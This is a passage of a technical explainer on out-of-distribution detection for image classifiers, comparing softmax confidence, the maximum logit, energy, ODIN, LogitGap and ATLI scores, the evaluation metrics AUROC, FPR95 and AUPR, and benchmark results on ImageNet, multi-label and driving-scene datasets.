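# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs: the maximum logit and related output scores compared with activation monitors

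## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector of one graded?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, which it has learned from labelled examples. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, and ImageNet-1K has a thousand. The list is fixed after training, so a picture of something that is not on it still receives a class, often with high confidence. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a crab that a model may confidently classify as "clapping", although its training data contains nothing related to crabs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91%.

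Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to catch such inputs so that a person or a cautious fallback procedure can deal with them. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that has learned certain kinds of skin lesion and may, in a clinic, be given a different skin condition or a patch of skin with no lesion at all.

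### From picture to class

Consider a photograph on its way through ResNet-50, a widely used network, here trained on ImageNet-1K. The picture enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network combines the numbers it receives into new ones, its activations, and the next layer works on those. The activations of the last hidden layer are the penultimate features, written z; in ResNet-50 they are a list of 2,048 numbers. A final linear layer converts them into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits:

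ℓ = Wz + b

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each class, and b holds one constant per class. A class gets a large logit when the features line up well with its row of weights. (Many derivations drop b and write only Wz, because moving the origin of the feature space absorbs the constants.)

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

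pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Softmax probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the largest probability. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits of 1, −2 and −3 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax also divides the full 100% among the known classes, with nothing left for "none of these", which is one reason a strange picture can get a confident label.

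Each step on this path loses information. The network reduces 2,048 features to a thousand logits, so some changes in z leave every logit unchanged. Softmax then discards the overall level of the logits. A detector can use the features, the logits or the softmax probabilities.

### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it is of the kind the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs about forty detection methods under common rules. Their definition compares two probability distributions over pairs of an input and its true label, the training distribution and a new one. The new distribution is OOD if, for any fraction below 1, some region of such pairs holds more than that fraction of the new distribution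 and a vanishing amount of the training distribution. In other words, the training data are absent where the new data are common. A picture of a car is OOD for an animal classifier because a car picture paired with the label "car" has zero density in the training distribution.

That definition applies to whole distributions, but a detector has to classify one picture at a time. In practice, a picture is ID if its true class is on the class list and OOD otherwise. For CIFAR-10, pictures of apples and mountains are OOD.

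An image can also look unusual without showing anything new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs look different because of changes in lighting, blur or style, but their true classes stay the same. Under the usual convention such inputs remain ID because, as *COOkeD* (2025) puts it, the classifier should be able to classify them. A detector that flags a blurry image of a dog has therefore made a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues defend the convention because a human annotator would not mark the blurry dog as something unknown, and because a system that abstains on every flagged input would waste any ability the classifier has to handle blur.

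An operator may well want to be alerted when night falls, particularly if the classifier does badly in the dark. But detecting such a change is a different task from detecting a new class, and most published scores measure only the second. The standard tests leave out covariate-shifted pictures. What Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum tests include them as familiar inputs, using sets such as ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles.

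The rule about the class list can be hard to apply, because a photograph may contain more than its label mentions. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, therefore use a stricter rule, which counts a picture as OOD only if no object from a training class appears anywhere in it, including the background. They describe a photograph of a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, in front of oranges, which are. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence and was therefore marked as missing an OOD image, while a weaker network was marked as detecting one because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

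### Near and far

Some OOD inputs are much harder to flag than others, so researchers group test sets by difficulty. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divided them by content into near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets, which also look plainly different. This division works well for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, with a hundred other classes of small photographs, is near-OOD, and pictures of handwritten digits are far-OOD.

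ImageNet-1K covers so much of the visual world that the meaning of the labels is not enough to group its OOD test sets, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how difficult they were for detectors in practice. The sizes below are for the original sets, except for SSB-hard, whose size is for the OpenOOD v1.5 version. The last column comes from a visual check by Bitterwolf and colleagues of 400 random images per set.

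| Test set | Group | Contents | Images | Share showing an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | classes close to ImageNet-1K in meaning | 49,000 | 41.6% |
| NINCO | near | 64 classes, every image inspected | 5,879 | none, by design |
| iNaturalist | far | plants of 110 species | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Textures | far | surfaces and objects with one of 47 patterns | 5,640 | 25.6% |
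| OpenImage-O | far | varied photographs from Flickr | 17,632 | 4.9% |

*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced SSB-hard, which is built using WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". Each candidate class is scored by adding up the path lengths through the tree to all thousand ImageNet-1K classes, and candidates with small totals go into the hard set. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO by hand after finding that many supposed outliers were actually in-distribution.

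The ImageNet grouping is based on measured difficulty, so detectors are expected to score worse on its near sets. Roughly two in five SSB-hard images contain a familiar object, so part of that set's difficulty may come from its labelling. The far group has also changed. Yang and colleagues used Textures and two sets of digits, and left out iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. A "far-OOD" average from 2022 therefore covers different images from one computed a year later.

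### A score and a threshold

Each detector discussed here has a scoring function s, which reduces an input x to a single number, and a threshold τ. The detector flags x as out-of-distribution if s(x) < τ and otherwise leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged. A common choice of τ lets 95% of held-out in-distribution images pass unflagged.

From here on, **a higher score means a more familiar input**. Some papers use the opposite convention. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) negates the largest logit so that high values mark anomalies. The ViM score of Wang and colleagues is also higher for more unusual inputs, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reverses its sign so that high values mean confidence. Multiplying a score by −1 converts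 between the two conventions, and the decisions stay the same if the alarm rule is reversed too.

Detectors differ in what they compute their scores from. Output scores use only the logits or the softmax probabilities. The simplest are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's confidence in its top class, and MaxLogit, the largest logit.

An activation monitor compares the activations inside the network with a record of how they behaved on familiar data. To make that record, someone runs familiar examples, called calibration data, through the finished network in advance. Hybrid scores use both the activations and the network's outputs. All of these detectors can be post-hoc methods, which attach to a finished classifier without retraining it.

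### AUROC

Suppose a detector gives three ID images the scores 9, 7 and 5, and three OOD images the scores 8, 4 and 2. There are nine ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The 9 is higher than all three OOD scores, and the 7 and 5 are each higher than the 4 and 2. So seven of the nine pairs, or 78%, are in the right order.

That percentage is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The curve plots, at each threshold, the share of one group that the detector correctly identifies against the share of the other group that it wrongly includes. A detector that guesses at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. The AUROC does not require choosing a threshold and depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not change it. It is also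 the measure that papers report most reliably, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found it in every work they reviewed.

Reversing the sign of every score puts each correctly ordered pair in the wrong order, and the AUROC drops to two pairs out of nine, or 22%. The scores contain as much information as before, but their ranking is backwards. A published AUROC well below 50% may come from a sign error like this, or the OOD inputs may really score as more familiar than inputs from the training classes.

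Calling the OOD group "positive" instead of the ID group doesn't change the AUROC, as long as the scores are also negated. Hendrycks and Gimpel show this with the identity P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of a normal input and E is the score of an abnormal one.

### FPR95 and the meaning of "positive"

FPR95, a stricter measure, is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Evaluators set the threshold so that the detector correctly classifies 95% of the positive group, then measure the share of the negative group that it misclassifies. A lower FPR95 is better, but papers disagree about which group is positive.

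*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID images as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID when 95% of ID images are accepted. Hendrycks and colleagues treat anomalies as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. OpenOOD used ID as the positive class in 2022 and OOD in 2023. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who drew attention to this mismatch, note that some papers never state which class they treat as positive.

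The six scores above show how much the error rate for the same detector and scores can depend on which group must be 95% right. With only three images in a group, getting 95% right means getting all three right. If every ID image must pass, the threshold can be no higher than 5, and one of the three OOD images, the one with score 8, also passes, which is an error rate of 33%. If every OOD image must be caught, the threshold must be above 8, and two of the three ID images raise false alarms, which is an error rate of 67%.

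In practice, an engineer can find the threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs using only familiar data, but finding the one that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of OOD inputs, which nobody has foreseen.

### AUPR, and what a good average can hide

AUPR, the last of the usual measures, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of the positive group that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its positive classifications that are correct, and it depends on how common each group is. With the threshold at 5 and ID as the positive group, the detector above accepts four images, three of which are ID, so its precision is 75%. If there were ten copies of each OOD image, it would accept three ID and ten OOD images, and its precision would fall to 23%, even though both error rates would stay the same.

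A random detector's AUPR is about the share of positives in the test, so the chance level varies between tests. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit classifier against several sets of out-of-distribution images at once, the AUROC was 91%. The AUPR was 76% with the digits as the positive class, where chance was 20%, and 98% with the out-of-distribution images as the positive class, where chance was 80%.

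None of these summary metrics guarantees that a single threshold will work in practice. Liang and colleagues tuned their detector, ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence, separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 images held out from that set. Zhang and colleagues think tuning on the test outliers leads to overoptimistic results, so they tune on separate images whose classes do not appear in the test.

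Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the detector ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using one threshold for all test sets, chosen so that ODIN wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. It missed 4% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, and 11% of those from LSUN, a set of scenes. Although its AUROC was fairly high on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, at 90%, it missed 51% of those images.

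## How do the maximum logit and related scores turn a network's output into an alarm?

Each output score triggers an alarm when it falls below the threshold τ. The scores differ mainly in how much weight they give to the largest logit's size and to its lead over the other logits.

### Softmax confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a detection score in 2016:

MSP = maxᵢ pᵢ

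Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to detect both misclassified and unfamiliar images, because classifiers tend to be less confident on these than on images they classify correctly.

They also warned against taking the probability literally. Softmax takes exponentials, so a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a lot, and even very strange inputs seldom get similar probabilities for every class. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on scene photographs from the SUN dataset. Its confidence on CIFAR-10 images was usually higher, so MSP still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 95%.

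Write m for the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(m) gives

MSP = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−(m − ℓⱼ))

MSP depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others, and it quickly approaches 1 as those gaps grow. With only one other class, doubling the gap from 5 to 10 raises MSP only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

### Ambiguity and the largest logit

Suppose a classifier has three classes, two similar breeds of dog and a truck. A photograph of a dog that could be either breed gets the logits 12, 11.5 and 2. An object unlike anything in the training data gets 4, 0 and −1. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.62 for the dog and 0.98 for the object, so a detector with any threshold between those values flags the dog and passes the object.

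The low score for the dog is a reasonable warning that the classifier may have picked the wrong breed, but it is wrong as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The network responds strongly to both breeds, and the only uncertainty is between them.

Long lists of fine-grained classes make this error common. If two classes tie for the largest logit, the MSP cannot exceed 1/2, and if ten classes tie it cannot exceed 1/10, however strongly the network responds to the picture. CIFAR-10's ten classes overlap little, but ImageNet-1K includes many that look alike. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed leaving out the normalisation and using the largest logit itself:

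MaxLogit = maxᵢ ℓᵢ = m

The dog now scores 12 and the object 4, which is the right order. The pytorch-ood library of detectors, which uses the opposite sign convention, does this calculation in one line of code (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.maxlogit*). In the first experiments, MaxLogit's AUROC was less than 0.2 percentage points higher than MSP's on CIFAR-10, but the gain was larger on datasets with more classes.

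MaxLogit also suits multi-label networks, which can assign several classes to one picture, such as a person, a dog and a bicycle. These networks pass each logit ℓ separately through the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)), so the resulting probabilities need not add up to 1. They don't use softmax, so they have no MSP. If an engineer applies softmax anyway, three equally high logits can get at most a third each, and the low MSP can make a picture full of familiar objects look out-of-distribution.

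MaxLogit works unchanged on a network that applies a sigmoid to each class. The sigmoid always rises with its logit, so MaxLogit ranks pictures exactly as the highest class probability would. On a network for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 70.7% with a softmax forced onto the logits and 90.3% with MaxLogit.

### KL matching

An early version of the same paper includes another remedy, which keeps the softmax and allows for the fact that some classes usually get less confident predictions than others. Hendrycks and colleagues called it KL matching. It needs a set of held-out familiar images but not their labels. The engineer groups these images by predicted class and averages the softmax probabilities within each group, which gives one template dₖ for each class k. For a new picture, the detector measures how far the softmax output p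 is from each template, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ d) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / dᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The smallest divergence over all templates is the anomaly score, and with a minus sign it becomes a familiarity score:

s(x) = −minₖ KL(p(x) ‖ dₖ)

Suppose the template for the dog's predicted breed is 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, because the network often splits its probability between the two breeds. The divergence from this template is 0.01 for the ambiguous dog and 0.42 for the unfamiliar object, whose output is too confident for that class. KL matching therefore correctly rates the object as more anomalous than the dog. It would fail if the network assigned the object to a class whose familiar images also get very confident predictions, because the object's output would then be close to the template.

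On ImageNet-1K, KL matching had an AUROC of 88.7% against 87.2% for MaxLogit, and the two tied on Places365, a set of scene photographs with 365 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues still preferred MaxLogit, which needs no extra data. Liu (2023) reported mixed results in a supplement on GEN, a newer softmax-based score. On average over two sets of scene photographs, KL matching again had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit (82.0% against 80.7%) but a worse FPR95 (71.0% against 64.9%). Plain MSP had a higher AUROC than either (83.1%).

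### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that takes in every logit but, unlike MSP, does not divide by the total:

energy score = log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The energy score gets its name from models that give probable inputs low energy. Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign in front of the logarithm, then reverse the sign for detection so that familiar inputs score higher.

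The energy score is a smooth version of the maximum. For K classes, the sum contains exp(m) and K − 1 other positive terms, none of them larger than exp(m). Taking logarithms gives

MaxLogit ≤ energy score ≤ MaxLogit + ln K

For the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, ln K is about 6.9, and the energy score reaches the upper limit when all the logits are equal. The logarithm of the softmax formula gives an exact link between the three scores:

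log MSP = MaxLogit − energy score

The energy score and MaxLogit differ by −log MSP, which is 0.01 when the classifier is 99% confident and 0.69 when it is 50% confident.

| Picture | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dog | 12, 11.5, 2 | 0.62 | 12 | 12.47 |
| Unfamiliar object | 4, 0, −1 | 0.98 | 4 | 4.02 |
| Same object with 8 added to every logit | 12, 8, 7 | 0.98 | 12 | 12.02 |

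Adding a constant to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged but moves MaxLogit and the energy score by that constant. Adding 8 to each of the object's logits makes it tie with the dog on MaxLogit and come close on energy. Both scores therefore rely on the network giving familiar pictures higher logits overall.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces such a difference. The training loss for a picture with true class y is −log p_y, which equals the energy score minus the true class's logit. A training step raises that logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its class's probability. Since the true class usually contributes most of the sum in the energy score, they conclude that training raises the score on familiar pictures.

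The argument is incomplete, because adding a constant to all the logits of one picture changes its energy score but not its softmax probabilities, and so leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, and any reliable difference in level must come from how the network builds its features. The same objection applies to the claim that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because a classifier's loss doesn't measure that alignment.

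In practice, the level of the logits often carries information. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image with a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, and a house-number image from SVHN with a confidence of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. By the identity above, their largest logits must be about 11.19 and 7.10, so MaxLogit would have separated this pair just as well.

Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network and tested it on six OOD datasets. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the average share of OOD images missed fell from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on Textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. They did not test MaxLogit, so their results do not show whether logits other than the largest contributed to the improvement.

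When there are many classes, the logits below the maximum can distort the energy score. Suppose a familiar picture gives one of a thousand classes a logit of 11 and the rest 0, while an unfamiliar picture gives every class a logit of 5. MaxLogit and MSP both rank the familiar picture higher. The energy score ranks the unfamiliar picture higher, at 11.9 against 11.0, because the exponentials of a thousand moderate logits add up to more than the exponential of one large logit.

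### Temperature and ODIN

Softmax can be made to preserve larger gaps by dividing all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before taking exponentials:

pᵢ(T) = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling is also a standard way to calibrate a classifier, which means making its confidence match its accuracy. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that calibration uses a much milder temperature than ODIN. Liang and colleagues tried values up to 1,000 for ODIN.

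Raising T to 10 changes the top probabilities to 0.431 for the dog and 0.439 for the unfamiliar object, which is still the wrong order. The order reverses between T = 14 and T = 15. At T = 1,000 the values are 0.3345 and 0.3343. Both are too close to one third to be useful as measures of confidence, but the dog ranks higher, and detection depends only on the ranking.

The reversal happens because exp(−g/T) is close to 1 − g/T when the gap g is small compared with T. The top probability then depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which Liang and colleagues write as U₁:

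U₁ = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ (m − ℓⱼ), summed over the other K − 1 classes

The dog's gaps are 0.5 and 10, which average 5.25, and the object's are 4 and 5, which average 4.5. At T = 1, the dog's softmax score depends mostly on the gap of 0.5, while at a high temperature the gap of 10 to "truck" counts in full.

The next term in the approximation lowers the score in proportion to the average squared gap divided by 2T. Liang and colleagues found that, among images with the same average gap, this squared term tends to be larger for familiar ones. For instance, a picture of a dog gets a logit for "cat" close to its logit for "dog" and a much lower one for "truck". The squared term therefore tends to lower the scores of familiar images more, and a high temperature shrinks the term. The benefit levels off above a temperature of about 100.

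A high temperature has a different effect on the energy score. With temperature T, the score is T log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T), which approaches MaxLogit as T goes to zero and the average logit plus a constant as T grows large. Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 and found that familiar and unfamiliar images became harder to tell apart, so they kept T = 1. This fits the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested the average logit on multi-label networks and measured AUROCs of 47.9% and 55.5%, close to chance.

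ODIN combines a high temperature with a small change to the picture. The detector computes how the logarithm of the top probability would change with each pixel value, then moves every pixel a small distance ε in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxᵢ pᵢ(x; T))

It then runs the altered picture x̃ through the network and uses the highest output probability as the score. For small ε, the log of this probability rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. Familiar images tend to have larger gradients, so their scores rise more. The extra step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass. Too large an ε makes detection worse.

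On a CIFAR-10 network tested with crops from Tiny ImageNet, Liang and colleagues reduced the share of OOD images missed from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. In a harder test, they trained the same kind of network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD inputs. The miss rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

These figures also reflect ODIN's tuning on each OOD test set, including a search over 21 values of ε. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search so that it needs no OOD images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding ODIN's procedure to MaxLogit raised the AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 87.2% to 88.8%.

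### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the average gap directly as a score:

LogitGap = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ (m − ℓⱼ)

The reason given for LogitGap is that familiar pictures tend to have both a higher top logit and lower remaining logits. Computed over all classes, LogitGap has the same formula as U₁, so it ranks pictures as a softmax at very high temperature does, without ODIN's change to the pixels. It keeps the size of the gaps between logits, which MSP compresses. Like MSP, though, it doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit, so it discards the overall level that MaxLogit and energy depend on.

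Liang, Hou and colleagues also prove that LogitGap misses no more OOD inputs than MSP once the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With a thousand classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, and at that point the two scores rank inputs almost identically. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer LogitGap to MSP at ordinary temperatures, where the evidence for it comes from experiments.

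LogitGap adds a cut-off to the older formula. It can average over only the N largest logits, because the logits of the least likely classes are much the same for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. To choose N, Liang, Hou and colleagues take at most 100 familiar images and simulate unfamiliar ones by interpolating between their features and adding noise. They then pick the N that makes the average of the runner-up logits differ most between the two groups. A fixed N of 20% of the classes did almost as well in their tests. A very small N brings back the problem of the ambiguous dog, which scores 0.5 with N = 2 while the object scores 4.

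Most of their tests use CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the written name of each class. The similarities serve as logits. With the ImageNet-1K class names and three OOD test sets, the version that selects N had an average AUROC of 79.4%, compared with 77.0% for MaxLogit. Its FPR95 was 74.9%, compared with 77.5% for MaxLogit.

On a ResNet-50 network for CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 48.2% with MaxLogit, 37.2% with plain MSP and 34.9% with LogitGap. LogitGap's gain over MaxLogit is much bigger here, but most of it comes from taking the other logits into account at all, which MSP also does. The AUROCs of the three scores lie within one point of each other.

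### ATLI

LogitGap always counts high runner-up logits as a sign of unfamiliarity. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, found that this is right for some networks and wrong for others. They point out that MSP, MaxLogit and energy all contain the top logit and differ in how they treat the rest: MSP subtracts a term for them, MaxLogit leaves them out, and energy adds them. Which treatment works best varies between networks for the same thousand ImageNet-1K classes, as their FPR95 figures show (lower is better):

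| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

The ResNet-50d result also limits the argument from fine-grained classes. Ambiguity between similar classes lowers MSP on familiar images for all of these networks, but MSP still did better than MaxLogit on ResNet-50d.

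ATLI, the method that Shijo and colleagues propose, learns the treatment for each network. It sorts the logits of a picture from largest to smallest and standardises each position in the list, subtracting the mean for that position over the training images and dividing by the standard deviation. If ℓ′₍ᵢ₎ is the standardised i-th largest logit, the score is

ATLI = ℓ′₍₁₎ + (1/|M|) Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ′₍ᵢ₎, summed over the positions i in a chosen set M

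Each cᵢ is +1 or −1, and |M| is the number of positions in M. To choose the positions and signs, ATLI makes examples of unfamiliar inputs from the training data. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are artificial penultimate features, drawn from the low-probability region of a Gaussian distribution fitted to the real ones. ATLI keeps the 10% of positions that best separate real images from these fakes, and sets cᵢ to +1 where the real images have the higher average and to −1 where the fakes do.

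Across six ImageNet-1K networks and six OOD test sets, ATLI raised the average AUROC from MaxLogit's 81.9% to 86.9% and cut FPR95 from 54.5% to 47.8%. EfficientNetV2's AUROC rose by eight points, but MobileNetV3's rose by only one. Setting up ATLI with a sample of 1,000 training images caused almost no loss in performance.

The choice of fakes matters much more than the sample size. With only the artificial features, the average AUROC fell to 77.2%, below that of MaxLogit, while blended images alone gave 86.4%. Shijo and colleagues also tried using the same positions, 10th to 80th, for every network and still reached 86.8%, but this figure is probably too high because they chose that range using results on real OOD test sets.

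ATLI's results suggest that LogitGap could do worse than MaxLogit on a network such as MobileNetV3, where adding the other logits works better than subtracting them, but neither paper tests the other's score.

### Work from 2026

Some classes get high logits on almost any picture. *TriScore* (2026) treats this as a fixed bias that the ordinary energy score mixes with evidence about the picture itself. To correct for it, TriScore subtracts each class's average logit on familiar calibration images from its logit on the new picture, then computes the energy score from the results. The full method combines this score with two other signals, one from probes of the decision boundary and one from the consistency of the output when the picture is transformed.

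In benchmarks for *CORE* (2026), scores computed from logits alone were the most consistent group across network architectures, though the best score in the group varied by network. However, any such score gives two images with the same logits the same value, even if their penultimate features differ.

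## How much did the maximum logit improve on softmax confidence when it was introduced?

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MaxLogit in 2019 and compared it with MSP on whole photographs, photographs with several labels, and individual pixels of driving scenes. MaxLogit had the higher average AUROC in all three settings, but the gain ranged from about a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10 to almost twenty points on MS-COCO. Throughout this section, FPR95 measures false alarms on ordinary inputs.

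### Whole photographs

The main test used two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet-1K and the other on Places365. Some of the OOD sets were synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (in which each pixel value is either the lowest or the highest possible) and computer-generated blobs. The others were photographs of textures and scenes, including Places69, whose scene categories do not appear in Places365. The appendix gives the AUROC for every set, in percent:

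| Trained on | OOD set | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| | Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 93 |
| | Blobs | 80 | 79 | 99 |
| | Textures | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| | LSUN | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| | Places365 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| | *Published mean* | *85.2* | *87.2* | *88.7* |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 93 | 96 | 93 |
| | Rademacher noise | 89 | 93 | 100 |
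| | Blobs | 72 | 98 | 93 |
| | Textures | 65 | 79 | 79 |
| | Places69 | 61 | 64 | 65 |
| | *Published mean* | *76.0* | *85.8* | *85.8* |

The published ImageNet mean of 85.2% for MSP is wrong; the six rows average 83.8%. The main text of the 2022 version gives 84.6%, which is the average without Blobs, but MaxLogit's 87.2% includes Blobs. Averaged over the same six sets, MaxLogit's gain is about 3.5 points, which is larger than the difference between the published means.

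The ten-point average gain on Places365, by contrast, overstates the typical improvement. More than half of it comes from Blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. Without Blobs, the average rises from 77% to 83%. The AUROC rose 14 points on Textures but only three on Places69, the most realistic test for a scene classifier. FPR95 on Places69 got slightly worse, from 88% to 89%, so either detector would flag almost nine in ten ordinary scenes in order to catch 95% of the new ones.

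Blobs are also the reason KL matching had the best average on ImageNet. Without Blobs, KL matching averages 86.8% and MaxLogit 89.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore lost little detection performance by preferring the more convenient MaxLogit.

On CIFAR-10, MSP averaged 90.08% and MaxLogit 90.22%. This tiny gain is only weak evidence that similar classes hurt MSP, because CIFAR-10 differs from ImageNet-1K in other ways, such as image resolution.

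### Twenty-two thousand classes

The version for the 2022 ICML conference added tests on networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 22,000 classes. Other researchers had found that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were very good at OOD detection after training on this collection, based on tests of whether they could tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10, so the training data already included many of the supposedly new kinds of object.

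They therefore built Species, a set of more than 700,000 photographs from the iNaturalist website. It covers 1,316 species that are not in ImageNet-21K, in ten groups such as fish, fungi and mammals. Compared with softmax confidence, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC from 54.6% to 63.2% on a residual network, from 53.7% to 61.9% on a vision transformer, and from 54.7% to 62.5% on an MLP-Mixer.

The gains were consistent but started from a very low baseline. In six of the ten groups, MSP had an AUROC below 50% on all three networks, which means that predictions tended to be more confident for the unknown species than for familiar images. MaxLogit did well on microorganisms (81% to 85%) but stayed at or below 50% on mammals. On two of the networks, its result for mammals was slightly worse than MSP's. This contradicts the paper's statement that MaxLogit did better on every OOD set, as does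 the ImageNet result for Blobs.

### Photographs with several labels

MaxLogit's biggest gains over MSP came on multi-label networks, for which MSP is a poor fit. Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-101 pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, gave it new final layers with a sigmoid for each class, and trained it on either MS-COCO or PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. The OOD images came from 20 other classes, including octopus, sunflower and croissant.

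| Detector | AUROC, PASCAL VOC | AUROC, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| MSP, with a forced softmax | 74.2% | 70.7% |
| Local outlier factor | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Isolation forest | 46.3% | 41.4% |

Local outlier factor, a general anomaly detector from 2000, compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's nearest neighbours (here, 20). A point in a much emptier spot than its neighbours is an outlier. Isolation forest divides the space at random and treats a point as anomalous if a few cuts separate it from the rest.

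Hendrycks and colleagues computed local outlier factor and a second general-purpose method on the penultimate features, which makes both activation monitors. MaxLogit beat the better of the two by at least 20 points, and its FPR95 on PASCAL VOC was 35.6%, against 84.0% for local outlier factor. But neither method uses the class labels, so the result shows little about monitors designed for trained classifiers.

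### Driving scenes, pixel by pixel

A car's camera may show a familiar street with one strange object in it. A semantic segmentation network classifies each pixel using a full set of logits for that pixel, so a detector can compute MSP or MaxLogit at every pixel and mark the strange region.

At the time, researchers often made test images by pasting foreign objects into photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that mismatched lighting and orientation can reveal such objects. For their StreetHazards dataset, they used the driving simulator CARLA to place 250 different 3D objects, including kangaroos and pirate ships, in street scenes and render them with the correct lighting. The training images came from three simulated towns and the 1,500 test images from two others.

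Their second dataset, BDD-Anomaly, uses real photographs from the driving collection BDD100K. They treated motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies and removed every image containing one from the training data, so the segmentation network never learned these classes. They kept 810 such images for testing.

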